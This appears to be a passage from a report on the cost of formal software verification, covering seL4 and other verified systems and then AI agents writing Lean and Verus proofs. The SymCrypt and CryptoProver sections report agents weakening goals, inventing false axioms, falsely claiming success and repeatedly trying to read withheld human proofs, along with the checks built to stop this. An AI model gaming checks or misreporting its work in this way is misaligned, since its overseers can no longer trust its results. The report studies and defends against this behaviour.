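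The best known of these is GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition* (2016) says it allows simple safety requirements and some requirements that something must eventually happen. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) notes that this restriction reduces the complexity from doubly to singly exponential in the number of basic statements, and to polynomial if that number stays fixed. Switching to full LTL brings back the worst-case complexity, and the paper proposes a method that combines the two so that the complexity rises more gradually.

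Even within one class of problem, running time is hard to predict. In experiments by Solar-Lezama and colleagues, synthesising a routine to count the 1s in an 8-bit word took about a second. The 16-bit version, with 173 unknown bits, took 17 minutes. Synthesising a routine to reverse the bits of a 64-bit word took only about a minute and a half, although the problem has the same logical form and three times as many unknown bits (522).

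A little human insight affected synthesis time more than size did. In a separate set of runs on the 16-bit counting routine, the synthesiser took 1,594 seconds when the programmer left everything open. It took 22 seconds when the programmer specified that the shift amount starts at one and that each step multiplies it by an unspecified number. According to *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012), the purpose of the method is to let the programmer supply the strategy while the computer works out the details.

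Theory puts firm limits on what any prover can do, however intelligent it is. No algorithm can verify every program, and every sound proof system will miss some safe ones. But these limits can't be used to predict how much work it takes to prove a particular operating-system kernel or compiler correct. People organised those programs so that they could understand them, and a theorem about the worst program of a given size is almost no guide to them. So far, people have found out how much work such a proof takes only by doing it and counting the hours.

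## What hand-made proofs of real systems cost

The most detailed record of how much work a proof takes comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel that a research group in Sydney designed and proved correct between 2005 and 2009. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can undo every other protection on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only the jobs that need this access, such as switching between programs and passing messages between them. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. To use anything the kernel controls, a program needs a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and the operations its holder may perform on it.

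### From specification to machine code

The proof links several descriptions of the same kernel. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines in Isabelle's language, defines what each call to the kernel does but not how. The executable specification below it contains all the data structures and algorithms. The developers first wrote this as a working prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, and translated it automatically into Isabelle. They then rewrote the kernel by hand in 8,700 lines of C, because Haskell programs depend on supporting software much larger than the kernel. A compiler turns the C into the binary, the machine code that the processor runs.

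For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready to run. The executable specification adds priorities and queues, and the C code stores the queues as linked lists. The proof shows that the C code can do only what the abstract specification allows, a relation called refinement. This establishes functional correctness, meaning that the kernel's behaviour matches its specification for every input. So if the proof's assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers.

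*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reported the finished proof down to the C code. Proving more than 150 invariants took about 80 percent of the effort in the step between the two specifications. A typical invariant is that each element's back pointer in a doubly linked list points to the element before it. The code that edits the list has to preserve this, and so does all other kernel code that writes through a pointer, because a stray write could damage the list.

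According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, the 2009 proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It left out the code that starts the machine and 600 lines of assembly language, and it assumed that the compiler was correct. The group later removed that assumption by using automatic solvers to check that the binary matches the C.

### The price of the first proof

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Of those 20, about 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, and the other 11 went into the seL4 proof itself. The proof is usually said to be 200,000 lines long, a figure that includes libraries and machine-generated proofs. Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's developers, puts the hand-written part at 165,000 lines in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025).

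Student projects and a port to another processor had already exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work found another 144. Many of these were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but some could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code checked for zero.

In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014), the team put the total cost at $362 per line of code, or about $3.1 million. The industry's rule of thumb for EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria security certification, is $1,000 per line, and EAL6 doesn't require a proof about the code. (The 2009 paper gave $10,000, which the team later called an embarrassing typo.)

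Comparisons with ordinary software are less settled. The 2014 paper puts verified software at about twice the cost of conventionally engineered software. *Proof Engineering* (Klein, 2016) puts it at two to three times, and *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) at about five times. Much of the spread probably comes from what each figure counts. A standard cost model predicts 4 person-years for a conventional kernel of this size. The project spent 22.7, nearly six times as much, which is close to the highest estimate. The lowest estimate is a forecast, since the team expected a repeat with the same tools to take 8 person-years, or twice the model's prediction.

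### Security theorems on top

A kernel can match its specification and still leak secrets if the specification permits it. The team therefore also proved integrity, which means that a program can't change data without permission, and confidentiality, which means that it can't learn data without permission.

Proving integrity took just 7.4 person-months. The C code does only what the abstract specification allows, so the team could prove integrity for the short specification, and the result then held for the code without extra work. They estimate that working directly on the code would have taken about ten times the effort.

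Confidentiality was harder to prove because it concerns pairs of runs. To show that program A learns nothing about program B's secret, one must compare two runs that differ only in the secret and show that A sees the same thing in both. This can fail when the specification leaves choices open. Suppose it lets the kernel set one of A's variables to either 0 or 1. Code that chooses 0 when B's secret bit is 1, and 1 otherwise, satisfies the specification but reveals the secret to A. The team had to remove every such choice that a program could observe and then repair the earlier proofs. They also replaced the scheduler with one that divides time between groups of programs on a fixed timetable. All this took 40.7 person-months.

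These theorems cover any untrusted program, whatever code it runs and whatever sequence of kernel calls it makes, provided that the system is configured correctly. However, the proofs assume that hardware devices can't write directly to memory. Confidentiality also requires all interrupts except the timer to be off, so drivers have to keep checking their devices for new data. The model contains no clock or caches, so the theorems don't cover attackers who learn secrets by measuring time. The seL4 project now claims functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality for binaries on ARM and 64-bit RISC-V processors.

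### A compiler, a cryptographic library and a hypervisor

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, a French research institute, wrote and proved in Rocq. A faulty compiler can put a security hole into correct code, and CompCert's theorem rules this out by showing that the machine code behaves as the C program does. The theorem doesn't mention an attacker. It covers every source program whose behaviour the C language defines, which excludes programs that overflow a buffer.

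HACL\* is a library of routines for encryption, hashing and signatures, and EverCrypt combines it with faster versions in assembly language. The developers write most of the routines together with their proofs in F\*, a language designed for verification, and a tool then produces C. They prove that each routine computes the function in its specification and stays within its own memory. They also prove that secrets never affect which branch the code takes or which memory address it reads. This covers attackers who can time branches and memory reads. The proofs don't address whether the ciphers themselves are hard to break, which cryptographers study separately using reductions.

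KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, lets one computer run virtual machines for several customers. A team at Columbia University modified it to create SeKVM, moving the functions that protect the customers' data into a small core. The team proved that this core keeps the data private and intact even if an attacker takes over the rest of KVM and the surrounding Linux system.

| System | What the team proved | Attackers covered | Code | Proof | Effort | Use |
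|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The kernel matches its specification; integrity; confidentiality | Any program on the kernel, but not one that measures time | 8,700 lines of C | 165,000 hand-written lines for functional correctness | 11 person-years, plus 9 on tools | Spacecraft, an autonomous helicopter, connected devices |
| CompCert (2009 version) | Machine code behaves as the C source does | None named; every source program with defined behaviour | About 6,000 lines of Rocq | About 32,000 lines, plus 4,000 defining the languages | About 3 person-years | Commercial compiler for critical software |
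| HACL\*/EverCrypt (2020 version) | Routines match their specifications, stay in their memory and keep secrets out of branches and addresses | Anyone who chooses inputs or times branches and memory accesses | 29,000 lines of C and 14,000 of assembly | 124,000 lines, including specifications and source code | Shared with a larger project, Everest | HACL\* code in Firefox, Linux and Python |
| SeKVM | The core keeps each virtual machine's data private and intact | Malicious virtual machines and a compromised Linux host, but not timing | 3,800 lines | 24,000 lines | About 2 person-years | Research system |

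seL4 has 19 lines of proof per line of code and SeKVM has about 6, but Heiser calls this ratio meaningless because it doesn't account for how much each team proved. His example is a sorting function. It is fairly easy to prove that the output is in order, but a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would also pass. A full specification also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Proving that for the same code takes much more work.

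### How proofs grow

The seL4 group has studied its own records to find out why some proofs take more effort than others. *Productivity for Proof Engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) compared six parts of the seL4 work and found that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, which accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in person-weeks. A separate study found that the length of a kernel call's code is roughly proportional to the length of its specification.

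In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) found that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement being proved. They measured size by counting the distinct definitions the statement relies on. The study covered 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate theorems from which people build large proofs, and about 215,000 lines of proof.

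A likely reason is that every operation has to preserve every invariant, so a system with 10 operations and 10 invariants needs 100 arguments, and one with 100 of each needs 10,000. Most of these arguments are trivial, but a person or program still has to make them.

A kernel ten times the size of seL4 would have about 87,000 lines of C and a specification ten times as long. If the same rule holds for whole systems, its proof would be 100 times as long, or 16.5 million lines. Since effort is proportional to the length of the proof, the 11 person-years would become 1,100, or 22 years of work for a team of 50.

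Splitting the system into independent parts greatly reduces the proof effort. If the larger kernel consisted of ten such parts, each the size of seL4, proving them correct would take 110 person-years in total, plus the work of proving that they fit together. Heiser makes the same argument for modular design but says seL4 itself can't be split this way, because almost everything in it depends on everything else.

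The estimate of 1,100 person-years is an extrapolation, and there are good reasons to distrust it. The study measured single lemmas, and the relation was much weaker until the researchers excluded definitions that a lemma mentions but its proof never uses. A later study of about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs found a good quadratic fit in only about 50, although software proofs were prominent among those.

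Comparing systems doesn't settle whether proof length grows with the square of specification length either. By Heiser's figures, seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long as SeKVM's and its proof is 6.9 times as long, fairly close to the 8.3 times that relationship would give. But CertiKOS, another verified kernel, has a shorter specification than SeKVM and a proof four times as long.

### Paying again when the code changes

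The first proof covers only one version of the code, and the team has to repair every proof that a later change breaks. The seL4 group automatically rechecks all its proofs after each change, so it at least finds out immediately which ones have failed.

The effort of repairing a proof after a code change depends more on which parts of the system the change affects than on its length. Small local optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. Adding a call that bundles several existing calls together took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove.

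A much larger change added interrupts, page tables and address spaces. It enlarged the Haskell prototype by 37 percent, and the new proofs took about 32 percent as much effort as had been spent up to then. If total effort grew with the square of the code's length, it would have risen by about 88 percent. The new features needed only minor adjustments to existing invariants.

Another change affected less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year to prove, or 17 percent of the original effort. It added single-use capabilities, which disappear after a program uses them to reply to a message. The kernel now had to create and delete capabilities in the middle of other operations, but the old invariants relied on this happening only under careful restrictions. Some of the conditions the team needed turned out to be false, so they had to change invariants and prove them again for the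 whole kernel.

According to a message on the seL4 mailing list, predicting these costs is "a bit of a black art", and anyone who wants a new verified feature outside the group's plans needs to bring enough money to pay for it. The one saving is that the verified code needs almost no bug fixes. By 2017 the seL4 proofs had grown to more than 600,000 lines, about three times their size in 2009, and all of them need maintenance.

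### Speed and skilled people

Early verified systems were slow. In the 1970s, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to verify a version of Unix. The simplifications that made proof feasible also made the kernel about ten times slower. Verisoft, a later German project that verified hardware, an operating system and applications together, accepted a slowdown of about a hundred times for its simplified kernel.

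The speed penalty is now much smaller. Passing a message between two programs takes 227 processor cycles on the verified seL4, about 21 percent more than the 188 cycles on the fastest unverified version. Klein and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster code, but each further gain is small and somebody has to fund another proof. In Leroy's tests, programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12 percent slower than those compiled with GCC using its usual optimisations. EverCrypt's fastest routines match or beat the best unverified ones.

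A bigger difficulty is that the main seL4 proofs cover a kernel running on a single processor core, while most computers now have several. *Adapting to demand* (Brecknell, 2020) listed multicore machines and the treatment of time as current research challenges for seL4. SeKVM's proof covers machines with several processors, though its specification is about a third as long as seL4's.

Person-year counts also don't show how specialised the work is. Somebody has to invent the invariants, guide the proof assistant and understand the kernel well enough to suggest a design that is easier to prove correct. The proof for seL4's fastest message path took one experienced engineer seven months of part-time work, and two beginners couldn't have done it instead. A team without such people has to train or hire them first, and none of the figures above includes the effort that takes.

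### Software that nobody designed for proof

Most software in use is older and larger than these systems. A verified version can sometimes replace software that has a narrow, stable interface. Firefox could adopt HACL\* routines one at a time because every implementation of a given encryption function has the same inputs and outputs. CompCert accepts ordinary C, so its users can keep most of their source code.

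SeKVM's developers kept the old software but moved its security-critical functions into a small core. This works when the property is limited enough for a small core to enforce. The core can keep one customer's data from another, but it can't make the rest of Linux work correctly. An attacker who controls Linux can still shut the virtual machines down.

Another option is to put the old software in a compartment. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter, has flown with seL4 on its mission computer. Flight planning and other critical functions run in their own compartments, while an unverified Linux system runs in a virtual machine. Professional attackers who started with full control of that Linux system could not escape it or interfere with the rest of the system. Adding a compartment takes far less work than verifying Linux, but engineers still have to divide the system so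 that nothing critical depends on the unverified part.

These projects show that a skilled team can prove a compiler, a cryptographic library or a small kernel correct, at a cost that is affordable where failure would be very expensive. They are much weaker evidence of the cost for typical software. The teams chose small targets with a purpose they could state precisely, and they could often change the design when a proof got stuck. The seL4 team made roughly 500 changes to its two specifications during the first step of the proof, about half of them only to make the proving easier.

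The best-known figures for effort also come from projects that finished, and some projects did not. After five person-years, the Los Angeles team had completed 90 percent of its specification but only 20 percent of its proofs. Verisoft's successor, Verisoft-XT, tried to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft's commercial hypervisor, but abandoned that proof and demonstrated some of its methods on a small, idealised hypervisor.

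## How well AI systems write proofs about code

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on AI systems taking over the labour that made seL4 so expensive. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how far language models could already do this. In what they call "vericoding", a model receives a formal specification and must return a program and a proof that the program meets it. They contrast this with "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain English and the model writes code that may have bugs.

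### The vericoding benchmark

One task is to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of 0s and 1s with the lowest digit first. The specification defines the value of a list as its first digit plus twice the value of the rest. It requires a function that takes two such lists and returns a third whose value is the sum of their values. The model fills in the missing code and proof, and the language's proof tool accepts or rejects them. After a rejection, the model gets the error messages and tries again. On most tasks it gets five attempts. It can change the program as well as the proof, so it is doing a small search over possible designs.

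The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a tool that adds specifications and proofs to the programming language Rust). In 2025, nine models solved 82% of the tasks they tried in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any one model solved it. The best scores by a single model were 67.5% in Dafny, by Claude Opus 4.1, and 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean, both by GPT-5.

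Pooling results from several models also inflates a second well-known figure, for an easier task in which the program already exists and the model only has to get Dafny to accept a proof of it. Bursuc and colleagues report that success rose from 68% to 96% in about a year, and Tegmark repeated the figures in a 2025 talk. The 68% came from one model, Claude 3 Opus, and the 96% from all the later models together. The best later model scored 89% on its own, which is a fairer comparison and still a large improvement.

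When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the solved tasks by hand, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language. A proof that code meets a weak specification is still valid, but it establishes less than the benchmark's builders intended.

### Why the languages differ

The tasks differ slightly between languages, so the scores alone can't show that Lean is harder than Dafny. *AlgoVeri* avoids this problem by using the same 77 classical algorithms, with the same requirements, in all three languages. Its scores are lower, but the languages rank in the same order.

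| Language | Vericoding, any of nine models | Vericoding, best single model | AlgoVeri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% | 40.3% |
| Rust with Verus | 44% | 30.9% | 24.7% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% | 7.8% |

Dafny uses an automatic solver for most of the logical work, so the model mainly has to supply loop invariants and a few intermediate claims. Dafny's integers are also unbounded by default, which makes arithmetic easy to reason about.

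Verus uses the same kind of solver, but it checks real Rust programs, whose integers have a fixed width. In the faulty buffer check from earlier, *n* + 2 ≤ 10, *n* can be as large as 255. Dafny would accept the whole-number argument for this check. Verus would reject the addition until the programmer showed that the sum fits in 8 bits, which would expose the bug. Verus's score is therefore lower partly because its system model is more accurate. Bursuc and colleagues add that Verus is newer, so models have seen fewer examples of it, and that automatic translations often confuse the numbers Verus uses in proofs with the ones the machine uses.

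In Lean, whoever writes a proof usually has to direct it step by step. A person sees the remaining goals after every step, while the models in the benchmark saw them only five times per task. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models had learned Lean mostly from mathematics. Neither handicap comes from Lean itself, and Microsoft chose Lean for the largest of the projects below.

### Newer scores

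Later researchers have rerun parts of the benchmark with better models or better search. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis that Tegmark supervised, kept the model fixed and changed the search. On a pilot set of Lean tasks, the model solved 46.2% when it repaired its own failed proofs, and 69.2% when a program around it split each proof into smaller goals and used the checker's feedback on every piece. This somewhat supports Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast that language models would be good at finding useful intermediate steps. But on a larger set, the method solved only 7 of 42 tasks that had resisted earlier attempts, and Tan's early results on code from a real cryptographic library were weak.

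That larger set is Verina, 189 Lean tasks that the vericoding benchmark also includes. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports a rise on Verina from 15% to 55% with small computing budgets, though it also gives credit for disproofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) tests newer models on Verina and two other Lean subsets, and leaves out the remaining subsets because of their specifications. Scores from these papers aren't directly comparable with the 27% from 2025.

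The newest results come from VeriSoftBench, a set of 500 tasks drawn from existing Lean verification projects. Each task provides the program and the theorem, and the model writes only the proof, so it doesn't have to search for a design. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) tested a 100-task subset in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 96 tasks inside the paper's purpose-built agent, at a listed cost of $111. Ordinary agents without special tools solved 93 to 100, so the subset can no longer distinguish between the best systems. The other 400 tasks may be harder.

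Models have done at least as well in pure mathematics. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), where systems write Lean proofs of mathematical theorems, four scored 100% in October 2026, the cheapest at $0.56 a problem. This is only indirect evidence about software, because a mathematical theorem comes with a settled statement and nobody has to update its proof to keep up with changing code.

### Microsoft's cryptographic library

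Most vericoding tasks have solutions of under 100 lines. SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, is harder to verify because its developers wrote the code for speed and for many kinds of processor rather than for ease of proof. Ho, Fournet and colleagues verified 16,680 lines of Rust written for SymCrypt (*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, 2026). AI agents wrote the proofs, which contain about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of Lean.

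Nearly half of the Rust is experimental code that SymCrypt doesn't distribute. According to Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, test builds of Windows already use two of the verified algorithms, SHA-3 and ML-KEM. Those two algorithms make up about a quarter of the total.

A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean. It relies on the Rust compiler to enforce the rule that while one part of a program has permission to change a piece of data, no other part may read or change it. For ordinary Rust, this rules out the stray writes that the seL4 team had to guard against, so Aeneas can leave memory out of the translation. For example, a Rust function that changes a number in place becomes a Lean function that takes the old number and returns the new one.

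ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys, should withstand quantum computers. It does its arithmetic modulo 3,329. A simplified version of one routine reduces a number *x* without a slow division. It multiplies *x* by 1,290,168, drops the lowest 32 bits of the product, multiplies what remains by 3,329, and subtracts that from *x*. For *x* = 5,000, dropping the bits leaves 1, so the result is 5,000 − 3,329 = 1,671.

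In the Lean translation, every arithmetic step either returns a number or fails, because the Rust version would stop with an error if the number didn't fit. The theorem is that for every *x* below 6,658, no step fails and the result is *x* modulo 3,329. The proof is only two lines long because the team's tools step through the function and prove the arithmetic facts automatically. Real routines are much longer, and about 14 of the agents' proofs are more than 500 lines long.

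Ho and colleagues transcribed the specifications from published standards into Lean almost line by line, sometimes with an agent's help, so that a reviewer can read the two side by side. They also ran the Lean versions on official test data. The core specifications come to 2,827 lines, much less to check by hand than 125,000 lines of proof. Reviewers also have to read the main theorem statements, because the models still tried to "cheat" by weakening a goal or adding an unsound assumption.

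#### What the proofs found

In experimental code for FrodoKEM, another key-agreement method, the proof failed on a function that tests whether two arrays are equal. The function combines all the differences into one 16-bit number, which is zero only if the arrays match. It then subtracts one, shifts the result right by 8 bits and keeps the lowest byte. For equal arrays, the subtraction wraps around to all 1s in binary, and the byte is 255, meaning "equal". But if the combined difference is 65,535, the result is also 255, so the function can report different arrays as equal. The shift should have been 16 bits. Ho and colleagues call the bug dangerous because the program could then return a value that depends on a secret it should have withheld.

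The proofs also exposed a fault in SHA-3, which returned some wrong bytes when a caller collected the output in pieces of certain lengths, and a wrong bound in an ML-KEM check. The SymCrypt team also found the SHA-3 fault independently by comparing implementations on test inputs, and an outside audit found the ML-KEM one, but only the proof shows that no other defects of the kind remain.

An agent took less than an hour to turn a known mathematical argument into a 1,400-line Lean proof that a loop in ML-KEM always ends. The loop fills an array with random numbers below 3,329 by drawing candidates between 0 and 4,095 and discarding those that are too large, so it would run forever if it never drew enough acceptable candidates. The argument is that the random number generator has finitely many states and never sends two of them to the same next state. It must therefore eventually return to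 its starting state, which contains enough zeros to supply acceptable candidates.

Agents did some of the design as well. For ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, an agent wrote a new Rust version that followed the standard and the existing C code. After the team optimised it, the verified program signed messages as fast as the C version and checked signatures more than twice as fast.

#### Speed and differences between models

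Ho and colleagues initially took about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM. By September 2026, an agent took about a week to formalise, write and verify a whole additional algorithm, plus a few days of human review. They decline to calculate a productivity gain from these times because both their tools and the models had changed in the meantime.

One study compared three models on seven hard proofs, each estimated to take a person hours and hundreds of lines. Only Claude Opus 5 finished all seven in single sessions. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each missed at least one. On average, Opus 5's successful runs took a little over a third as long as Opus 4.8's and cost about 40% as much, for proofs of similar length. These averages leave out the time and money spent on proofs Opus 4.8 never finished, so the real gap may be wider, but seven proofs are too few to measure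 it well.

The theorems don't cover timing. SymCrypt's developers wrote the code to take the same time whatever the secret is, and they test it for timing leaks. The trusted base also includes the Rust compiler, the translation into Lean, and hand-written descriptions of special processor instructions.

### CryptoProver and the curve25519-dalek library

Ho and colleagues do not give a total cost for SymCrypt. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) records all spending on a smaller target, curve25519-dalek, a library that does elliptic-curve arithmetic for the messaging app Signal. Three people had already spent five months verifying the library with Verus.

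Sun and colleagues kept the program, a trusted library of arithmetic facts, and the contracts of the program's public functions, which state what each function requires and guarantees. They deleted the proofs, the helper lemmas and the internal specifications, which are the intermediate claims that connect the contracts to the library. Their system, CryptoProver, had to rebuild everything they deleted. It runs a general-purpose coding agent in a loop and checks the result after every round.

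With Claude Fable 5 as the model, CryptoProver finished in 11.4 hours for $466.99. Verus accepted the whole library, with 2,031 checks and no errors. A repeat with Opus 4.8 also succeeded, but it took 62.3 hours and cost $856.55. Both runs got stuck on the same proof obligation, where splitting the proof into smaller lemmas helped but giving the solver more time didn't.

The agent couldn't make its job easier by writing weak internal specifications, because the fixed contracts would not follow from them. It accidentally wrote some false ones. In one case, a machine-checked counterexample showed that a lemma's precondition was too weak, and the agent corrected it.

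#### Stopping false success

An early version of the system performed much worse than it appeared to. It started from a copy of the library with every proof emptied and reported completing 97.1% of the checks. Sun and colleagues audited the result by hand and found 11 "proofs" that rested on axioms the agent had made up. Ten of these axioms were false, including one under which any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point on the curve. Another five proofs worked locally but broke neighbouring modules.

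The prompt had forbidden both kinds of failure. It had also forbidden changes to the specification, but a program enforced that rule, and the specification stayed unchanged through all 451 rounds of work. In a fresh session, the same model later proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45, so the problem wasn't a lack of ability.

CryptoProver now has eight automatic checks, which Sun and colleagues call gates. Verus lets a programmer write a placeholder in place of a proof and then treats the claim as proved, so several gates check for skipped proofs. A round of work counts only if it leaves fewer placeholders than before, adds no axioms and uses no other construct that skips a proof. The specification must match, byte for byte, a copy that the agent can't access. Other gates protect the checking tools and the trusted library from edits, and make Verus recheck every file the agent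 has changed.

To prevent copying, another gate rejects any round in which the agent reads source code from the project's version history, which might still contain the human proof. For the main experiment, the team also kept the human proofs off the machine.

Sun and colleagues tested what this apparatus contributes by giving the same model the same task without it. The model stopped after 7.42 hours and $1,117.17, claiming success although five compiler errors and two verification errors remained. It also tried 38 times to look into the version history. Each setup was run only once, so the difference in cost means little, but the false claim of success fits the earlier pattern.

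The finished proof doesn't appear to be a copy of the human version. It has 196 proof functions, compared with 235 in the human version, uses about half as many lines, and shares only 88 function names. Some of the shared names came from the remaining code, which still referred to deleted lemmas by name. But the agent did have some help from the verified version, because about 5,800 lines of its comments remained in the files, and three of them described proof strategies.

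CryptoProver also verified the standard, portable version of chacha20, an encryption routine from the RustCrypto project. People wrote the specification from the published standard, and Opus 4.8 produced the proof in a single round that took 15 minutes and cost $4.14. Nobody had verified this code before, so there was no earlier proof of it to copy, though verified versions of the same cipher exist elsewhere. The task was also very small, with only 13 items for Verus to check.

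### What a proof costs

In a third experiment, CryptoProver kept every specification in curve25519-dalek and filled in only the missing proofs. It completed 1,430 of 1,433, including five that the human team had left open. These projects give a rough idea of prices. For SymCrypt, Ho and colleagues estimate "a few dollars" per line of Rust; the table uses $3.

| Work | Recorded or estimated AI cost | Cost per unit |
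|---|---|---|
| SymCrypt, 16,680 lines of Rust | about $50,000 at $3 a line | about $10 per theorem, or 40 cents per line of proof |
| curve25519-dalek, proofs and internal specifications | $466.99 | $2.38 per proof function |
| curve25519-dalek, proofs only | $748.02 | 52 cents per proof, or about 3 cents per line |
| chacha20, portable version | $4.14 | 32 cents per checked item |

A theorem in SymCrypt can cover a whole algorithm, while one of the 1,430 proofs may be a single arithmetic fact, so the two units aren't equivalent. Verus's solver also handles proof steps that have to be written out in Lean, which probably explains part of the gap in cost per line.

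A few dollars is roughly a hundredth of seL4's $362 per line of code, but the seL4 figure includes salaries, design and programming, while the new ones cover only the models' usage fees. Cryptographic routines are also easier to verify than a kernel, since each has an exact public standard and they depend on each other much less than a kernel's parts do. The figures for CryptoProver leave out the $1,452 spent on the early campaign with the invented axioms, and the work of building the system that replaced it.

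Nobody has measured how much work it takes to keep these proofs up to date, though repairs were a large part of the effort for seL4. Ho and colleagues report that agents take over much of the tedious repair work when code or tools change, but give no figures. The agents' proofs may be harder to repair by hand. In the proofs-only experiment, the agent called the solver's nonlinear arithmetic mode 409 times, compared with 92 in the human version. When such a call fails after a change, the error message may not identify the algebraic step that broke.

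### What people still did

In both projects, people did the work that a proof checker can't check, and much of the preparation:

- They wrote or reviewed the specifications and decided which theorems were worth proving.
- They chose the assumptions. The curve25519-dalek proof rests on 48 axioms, and SymCrypt's on descriptions of 133 processor operations, 11 of which are simply assumed.
- For curve25519-dalek, they divided the library into targets and chose the order in which the agent tackled them.
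- They built the tools. Aeneas needed 29,000 lines of new Lean support, and CryptoProver's gates came from studying its failures.
- For SymCrypt, they reviewed each stage, and agents needed permission to change a specification, an axiom or the program.

AI agents drafted parts of the SymCrypt specifications, but people had to review the drafts because Lean can't catch mistakes in them.

### Signal Shot and the new companies

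Signal Shot is a public project to verify the code behind Signal. Tegmark said in November 2025 that his group was verifying Signal and that it would be the first formally verified messaging app. Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, set out the project's stages in April 2026:

1. Prove security properties of Signal's protocols as abstract designs and, in parallel, prove that individual functions in the code meet their specifications.
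2. Connect the two, so that the security theorems apply to the code.
3. Verify how the app manages sessions and how the protocols work in combination.

At that point the project had a Verus proof of curve25519-dalek, a separate Lean effort on the same library, and tools that show which functions have specifications and proofs. A verified messaging app was still a goal, because the project was still asking volunteers for specifications and proofs of the remaining stage-one functions. In the slides, as in the other projects, people write the specifications and agents can write proofs.

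Companies have entered the field too, among them Harmonic, whose Aristotle system, according to Tan, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### How far the evidence reaches

Benchmarks are the best evidence of how models and languages differ, because every system faces the same tasks under the same rules. They are less reliable for predicting how a system will do on a real project. Many tasks come from public collections, so a model may have seen the solutions in training. In CryptoProver, too, sealing off the machine stops an agent from looking up the human proof, but the model may already have learned it in training. The two proofs overlap little, so the model probably didn't recall the whole proof, but it could still have remembered useful ideas.

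Results also depend on how a benchmark is scored. *Vero* (2026), which asks agents to build whole verified repositories in Lean, gives credit only when every specification has a proof. Easy specifications can inflate a partial score, and a missing proof may mean that the program is wrong. The 82% for Dafny is the share of separate small tasks solved. If a program needed 20 such parts and a system independently succeeded at each with probability 0.82, it would complete the whole program about 2% of the time. The parts of a real program aren't independent, and an agent can keep trying, but the calculation shows why a high score on small tasks doesn't imply a high score on large ones.

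Sun and colleagues say that CryptoProver's 11.4 hours and the earlier five months are not directly comparable. The five months are calendar time for three people, while the 11.4 hours exclude the time people spent supplying the contracts, the trusted library and the order of work. Sun and colleagues also tuned CryptoProver's prompts and gates on curve25519-dalek and chose both libraries partly because they suited the method.

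Even so, the large projects provide evidence that benchmarks can't, and their results don't depend on trusting the agents or their developers, because Verus and Lean accepted the finished proofs. Microsoft has published its proofs for SHA-3 and ML-KEM, and anyone can recheck them. Readers do have to trust the reported costs, hours and amount of human help, and the people reporting them belong to a small, connected group. Tegmark's foundation built the vericoding benchmark, hosts the human proof of curve25519-dalek and runs Signal Shot, whose listed collaborators include one researcher from the SymCrypt study and one from the CryptoProver paper. All three targets also implement published mathematics. For an ordinary business application, somebody would first have to write the specification from scratch, and none of these projects measured how long that takes.

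## A case study in depth: the proof of Signal's messaging code

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had written a machine-checked proof about the encryption code behind the messaging app Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) introduced the system they used, AlphaProof Code. It shares its name with AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

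The SymCrypt and curve25519-dalek proofs show that individual routines compute the right mathematical functions. DeepMind's proof covers what an attacker can achieve against a whole conversation. DeepMind's agents worked on the compiled machine code, so a compiler bug that broke one of the proved properties would have blocked the proof. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes Signal Shot as a joint effort with Signal and Tegmark's foundation. That project starts from the Rust source code, so it relies on the compiler being correct.

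### What the protocol promises

Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages all use the Signal protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on keys and encrypting messages so that the companies carrying them can't read them. DeepMind's theorems concern four of its promises:

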